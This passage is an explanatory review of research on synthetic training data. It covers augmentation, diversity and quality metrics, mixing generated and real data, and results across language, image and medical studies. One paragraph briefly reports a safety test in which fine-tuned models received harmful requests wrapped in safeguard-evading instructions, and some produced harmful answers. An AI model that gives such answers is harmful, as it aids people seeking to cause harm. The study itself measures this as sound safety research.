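The researchers also tested where the benefit of augmentation came from. Normally the program alters a picture afresh each time the network trains on it, so the network trains on many versions. In a second set of runs, they altered each picture only once, before training, so there were no more distinct pictures than without augmentation. Almost every augmentation then did worse than no augmentation, and the few small gains were within the margin of error. They concluded that augmentation helps only if it adds distinct examples, and that Affinity and Diversity indicate how useful those examples are.

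### Synthetic text for pretraining

Chen, Waheed and colleagues ran a much larger test with language models in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024). To measure diversity, they had a language model identify the features that distinguish the texts in a collection, then sort ten random texts into groups by those features. The score is the number of groups divided by the number of texts per group, averaged over 5,000 rounds. Five groups of two score 2.5, and two groups of five score 0.4.

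In one study, researchers used GPT-4o to write textbook-style passages on topics taken from Wikipedia, varying the number of topics and the number of passages per topic. They mixed each set with the same 34 billion tokens of real text and pretrained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They gave the smaller sets more weight so that every set counted as 4.5 billion tokens.

| Topics | Passages per topic | Distinct synthetic tokens (billions) | Times each token counts |
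|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.58 | 7.8 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 1.01 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 1.48 | 3.0 |
| 300,000 | 10 | 1.74 | 2.6 |
| 300,000 | 20 | 3.04 | 1.5 |
| 300,000 | 30 | 4.43 | 1.0 |

The sets with 300,000 topics generally had higher diversity scores, and average accuracy on eight benchmarks followed the score closely. But these sets also contained more distinct text, so training on them involved less repetition. The number of passages per topic gives better evidence about the effect of diversity itself. As it increased, both diversity and accuracy rose at first and then levelled off or fell, even though every extra passage added distinct text and reduced repetition.

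Chen and colleagues then kept the generator and the full list of 620,000 topics fixed and changed the prompt. Asking for different styles, such as a blog post or an academic textbook, raised both diversity and accuracy, and adding a target reader raised them further. Giving the generator several topics to combine freely made the text less diverse than giving it one. Text from the best prompt also beat Cosmopedia, a public collection of synthetic text about twice the size, but a different and probably weaker model wrote most of Cosmopedia, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

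The larger model gained more from diverse data than the smaller one. In the smaller model, accuracy after pretraining levelled off as diversity increased, but accuracy after fine-tuning kept improving.

### Answers from one model or several

Schaffelder and Gatt also included larger models in their experiment comparing training answers from one model, four models and people. They had small, medium and large language models answer about 15,000 questions. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on every version of the answers, and an 8-billion-parameter one only on the answers from people and the small models.

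The table shows how predictable the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model's answers were to the original model, measured by perplexity (higher means less predictable).

| Authors of the training answers | Small authors (7–10 billion parameters) | Medium authors (70–123 billion) | Large authors (over 400 billion where known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama model | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.26 | 1.42 |

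The figure was 1.20 before fine-tuning and 2.41 after training on human answers. Models trained on answers from four authors also predicted human-written text better than models trained on answers from one author.

However, answers from any one unfamiliar model might have broadened the trained model's output as much as answers from four authors did, because the single author was always a Llama, from the same family as the model in training. The original 8-billion-parameter model had a median perplexity of 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on those of other small models and 7.04 on human answers. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they cannot separate diversity from the other effects of mixing authors, such as differences in style.

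The models were also tested as judges for bias toward their own summaries of news articles over those of other writers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this bias was 0.258 before fine-tuning, 0.193 after training on one author's answers and 0.159 after training on answers from four authors. Training on human answers removed it (−0.013).

The results for safety were mixed. Schaffelder and Gatt gave the models harmful requests wrapped in instructions designed to get around their safeguards, and counted answers that were both harmful and well written. The 70-billion-parameter model gave such answers less often when its training data came from a single medium-sized model than when it came from a single small one. When the data came from four models, it gave them more often as those four models increased in size. The researchers suggest that several large models may give conflicting signals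 about what to refuse, but did not test this.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

In their 2024 survey of synthetic data for language models, Havrilla and colleagues concluded that quality mainly helps on *in-distribution* tests, which come from the same distribution as the training data, and that diversity mainly helps on *out-of-distribution* tests, which come from a related but different one. This is to be expected, because if the training data already cover everything on the test, examples from elsewhere take up space in a limited training set, but if the test comes from a different distribution, some of those examples may be close to it. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's census experiment followed this pattern, since flattening the sample made predictions worse in California and better in most other states.

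The survey's main evidence includes two studies that found a trade-off between quality and diversity. In 2023 Fan and colleagues generated many versions of ImageNet with text-to-image models. The versions whose pictures were easiest to recognise tended to be less varied. Classifiers trained on them did well on ImageNet but generalised less well to other photographs than classifiers trained on more varied, lower-quality sets. Bukharin and Zhao selected a fixed number of chatbot instructions using a weighted sum of quality and diversity. Giving quality more weight improved answers overall, but answers to the hardest requests improved when diversity had more weight.

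Other work in the survey varied the number of tasks. In an experiment on rewriting strings of symbols, a model did better on new tasks after training on many tasks with a few examples each than on fewer tasks with the same total number of examples. With a collection of more than 1,600 kinds of instruction, training on more kinds improved results on unseen kinds, but using more than 64 examples of each had little effect. The survey also lists exceptions, including studies in which performance was lower when diversity was higher.

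A year later, Havrilla and colleagues tested the claim directly in *SPARQ*, using generated mathematics problems. They used MATH, the source of their seed problems, as the familiar test and AIME, a harder competition, as the unfamiliar one. Their first experiment contradicted the claim. Of four generation methods, the one that produced the least diverse data gave the best results on both tests. Training on its problems led to a score of 47% on MATH, compared with 44% for the method that produced the most diverse data and 38% without synthetic problems. But each method generated the same number of problems, and the simplest method produced more usable ones, so the training sets differed in size.

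The second experiment compared training sets of the same size. The researchers chose between 4,096 and 32,768 problems, with one solution each, from about 150,000 usable problems made by the simplest method. They chose at random, for quality, for diversity of mathematical skills, or for both quality and diversity. On MATH, choosing for quality beat choosing for diversity. On AIME, with 96 attempts per problem, the model trained on diverse problems solved 25%, compared with 19% for random selection. Choosing for both was best or close to best on both tests.

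This supports the survey's claim, with two qualifications. First, *SPARQ* defines quality as difficulty, scoring a problem higher the less often a model solves it. Harder problems were also more likely to have wrong reference answers, judging by a stronger model's answers. Yet raising the average quality score from 0.2 to 0.8 improved accuracy on MATH by more than 2.5 percentage points. So the experiment shows that hard problems help on a familiar test, even when more of them have wrong answers, but it provides little evidence about closeness to real data.

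The second qualification is that an AIME problem counted as solved if any of the 96 attempts was right, and the advantage of diverse data was not clear below about 16 attempts. Diverse training may therefore have made the model's attempts more varied without improving its typical attempt. On a test of 30 questions, the length of one year's AIME, 6 percentage points would be about two questions.

Diversity can also help on familiar tests. Wang and colleagues varied the number of seed problems used to generate synthetic school arithmetic. As coverage increased, accuracy rose on a test from the same collection as the seeds. Their narrowest dataset was generated from about seven seeds, so it must have missed many of the kinds of problems on the test. *SPARQ* started from 7,500 seeds, which probably covered MATH well already. The survey's rule seems to hold only once the training data cover the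 familiar test.

Image experiments give less specific evidence about diversity. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) selected generated images and found that classifiers trained on them did best on unfamiliar versions of several benchmarks, such as photographs with noise or heavy compression. Its selection method favours informative images as well as varied ones, so variety may not explain the result.

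### When a few good sources beat many

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on training data for models that reason step by step. Each run fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples, usually with answers written by DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ranked dozens of question sources by how well models trained on each source alone performed, then mixed the best ones. Using only the top one or two sources produced better models than using the top 8 or 16.

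This is good evidence that variety of sources isn't worth a large loss in quality. But a mixture of 16 sources has to include some that had already done worse in the same kind of test, and the differences between sources were large. The model scored 58.8% on mathematics benchmarks when trained on one source of mathematics questions and 38.6% when trained on another. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the extra sources are as good as the first. One large source may also cover more kinds of question than several small ones.

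*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reached the same conclusion for long worked solutions in mathematics and programming, and found that adding lower-quality sources made models worse. It took its ranking of sources from *OpenThoughts*, so the two results are not fully independent.

Guha and colleagues found that choosing difficult questions helped, but none of the many ways they tried to filter out bad answers made a significant difference. Collecting up to 16 answers per question was also an effective way to enlarge a dataset. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which covers questions about images, measured the effect of adding answers while keeping the sources of questions the same. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 50.5% with one answer per question, 52.7% with two, 52.9% with four and 55.2% with eight. The paper credits the diversity of the answers, but adding answers also made the dataset larger. A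 fair test would compare eight different answers per question with the same number of examples drawn from more questions.

In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (September 2026) recorded three quantities for each example during training. *Confidence* is the average probability that the model gives to the example's label, *variability* is how much that probability fluctuates, and *correctness* is how often the model predicts that label. They then trained new models on a third of the data, chosen by one of these quantities or at random. The table shows the results for correctness and confidence, as percentage accuracy at sorting film reviews into five levels of sentiment.

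| Author of the training data | All data | Random third | Third with highest correctness | Third with highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.0 | 17.6 |
| Olmo | 43.0 | 17.6 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Qwen | 40.4 | 37.0 | 35.5 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 12B | 38.3 | 38.7 | 42.4 | 19.9 |
| People | 58.1 | 54.2 | 59.3 | 56.5 |

Choosing examples by correctness beat random choice for three of the four language models, and for the same three on Yelp reviews, an unfamiliar test. The easiest synthetic examples, those with the highest confidence, often produced poor classifiers, while the easiest human examples worked nearly as well as the full human set.

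Some of these differences may be accidents of training. The two classifiers that scored 17.6% both scored exactly 20.0% on Yelp, the score a classifier would get by giving every review the same rating if all five ratings were equally common. One of them had trained on a random third of Olmo's data, so choosing easy examples can't be the only cause of the failure.

Lago and colleagues did not vary diversity, and they removed near-duplicates before any training. They often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many examples as the human datasets contained to end up with sets of the same size. Their results therefore concern which examples to keep after near-duplicates have been removed. A high correctness score doesn't prove that a label is true, because a model can also learn a consistent mistake.

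### Greater variety, greater distance

*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* describes one of the few experiments that deliberately varied diversity. The researchers tested seven levels of diversity on each of two tasks, with the same number of examples at every level. For questions about long documents, they lowered diversity by replacing some generated questions with paraphrases of others. For completing short stories, they changed the number of topics in the prompts. They fine-tuned models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and measured the loss on real test data.

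On both tasks, loss fell as diversity rose, but no synthetic set did as well as real data. The synthetic data seems to have fallen short for a different reason on each task. The generated questions were close to real ones, but in a plot of embeddings, even the most varied set covered only a small part of the area the real questions did. The generated stories spread over a wider area than the real ones, but their distribution differed, including in length.

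The stories also moved further from the real data as they became more varied. Their KL divergence from real stories rose from 2.45 at the lowest level of diversity to 3.02 at the highest. For the questions, it stayed between 0.006 and 0.011 even though a plot shows large gaps, so KL divergence probably missed most of the problem there.

The effect of diversity also depended on model size. In another test, which varied the number of questions per document, the 124-million-parameter model got worse as diversity increased, while the 1-billion-parameter model improved and then declined. The paper suggests that long documents are difficult for small models, and that varied questions about them are harder for these models to fit.

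Two other papers report benefits from variety, though neither rules out every other explanation. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) trained object detectors on synthetic images based on 128 real ones. With the number of synthetic images held constant, the gains grew as the prompts and layouts used to generate them became more varied. Varying both helped more than varying prompts alone. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) prompted a language model for twenty examples at a time instead of one. The examples repeated phrases less, and classifiers trained on them improved, by 43.8 percentage points on a task involving security requirements. Generating twenty at once allows each example to depend on the earlier ones, but it may also change how difficult the examples are or how well they fit their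 labels.

None of these experiments varies fidelity and diversity fully independently. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues came close by comparing hundreds of augmentations, so they could look at one score while the other was roughly constant. But the scores are not independent, because an augmentation that damages pictures can lower Affinity and raise Diversity together. *SPARQ* selected for quality and diversity separately and together, but its quality score measured difficulty. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard held fidelity fixed by using only real records, which isolates the effect of spread, but only for data with no fidelity problem. A complete test would need at least four training sets, one for each combination of high or low fidelity and high or low diversity, all with the same number of distinct examples and the same difficulty.

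### Filling gaps with real data

A developer who cannot make a generator cover everything can add real examples. Suppose the managers of the nature reserve have 10,000 generated photographs, none of them showing a fox, and add 500 real ones. If foxes appear in 10% of real photographs, the mixture will contain about 50 photographs of foxes. Real photographs make up 500/10,500, or 1/21, of the mixture, so every kind of photograph appears at no less than 1/21 of its real frequency. The density ratio, which was infinite for foxes, is now at most 21. If real examples make up a share λ of the mixture, the ratio can't exceed 1/λ, whatever the generator leaves out.

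The app's error on visitors' photographs is then at most 21 times its error on the mixture. This guarantee is weak, but there was none without real photographs. The managers can strengthen it by giving the real photographs more weight. Rare kinds remain a problem. If otters make up 0.5% of real photographs, a sample of 500 will include two or three otter photographs on average, and there is an 8% chance that it will include none.

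The effect of synthetic examples depends on whether they replace real ones or add to them. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* tested both. With the total fixed at about 20,000 examples, replacing even 10% of the real data with synthetic data raised the test loss, and replacing more raised it further. With only about 2,000 real examples, adding synthetic questions generally helped, although the 1-billion-parameter model got worse when about 80% of the mixture was synthetic. Less varied questions sometimes helped more than varied ones. Adding synthetic stories, which were further from the real data, made models gradually worse.

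Chen and colleagues pretrained models on a fixed 34 billion real tokens mixed with 12.9 billion synthetic ones, which they weighted to count as anywhere from 1 billion to 50 billion. Accuracy generally rose up to a weight of 20 billion and dropped sharply once the synthetic text outweighed the real text. At a weight of 50 billion, each synthetic passage counted almost four times, so repetition may have caused the drop as much as the smaller share of real text did.

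The broadest evidence comes from medicine, where privacy rules and the cost of expert labels make real images scarce. A systematic review of 160 studies of synthetic medical images (Folguera-Profitós, 2026) found that models trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than models trained on real ones. For segmentation (outlining an organ or a tumour), the median change in the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the predicted and true outlines overlap, was −10.2%.

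Adding synthetic images to real ones usually helped. For classification, the median improvement was 4.3% in accuracy, 7.8% in precision (here, the share of positive predictions that are right) and 5.3% in recall (here, the share of true cases found). For segmentation, the Dice coefficient improved by only 1.2%. Small errors in generated detail may harm segmentation more than classification, because outlining a tumour depends on exact edges.

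These medians may be too favourable. Folguera-Profitós judged only 60 of the 160 studies to have a low risk of bias, and researchers are less likely to publish a method that made their model worse. The studies were too varied to pool formally. About three-quarters of them used generative adversarial networks, which are prone to mode collapse, so training only on the output of newer generators might work better. The review also can't show whether the synthetic images helped by filling gaps in the real data or just by adding more examples.

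Real data may also be more useful at the end of training. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that accuracy fell by almost 50% when they turned every CIFAR-10 picture upside down throughout training. But when they did so only for the first third of training and then switched to the original pictures, the network ended up more accurate than one trained only on the originals. They made the altered pictures from the originals, so it remains to be tested whether the same order would work as well with generated data.
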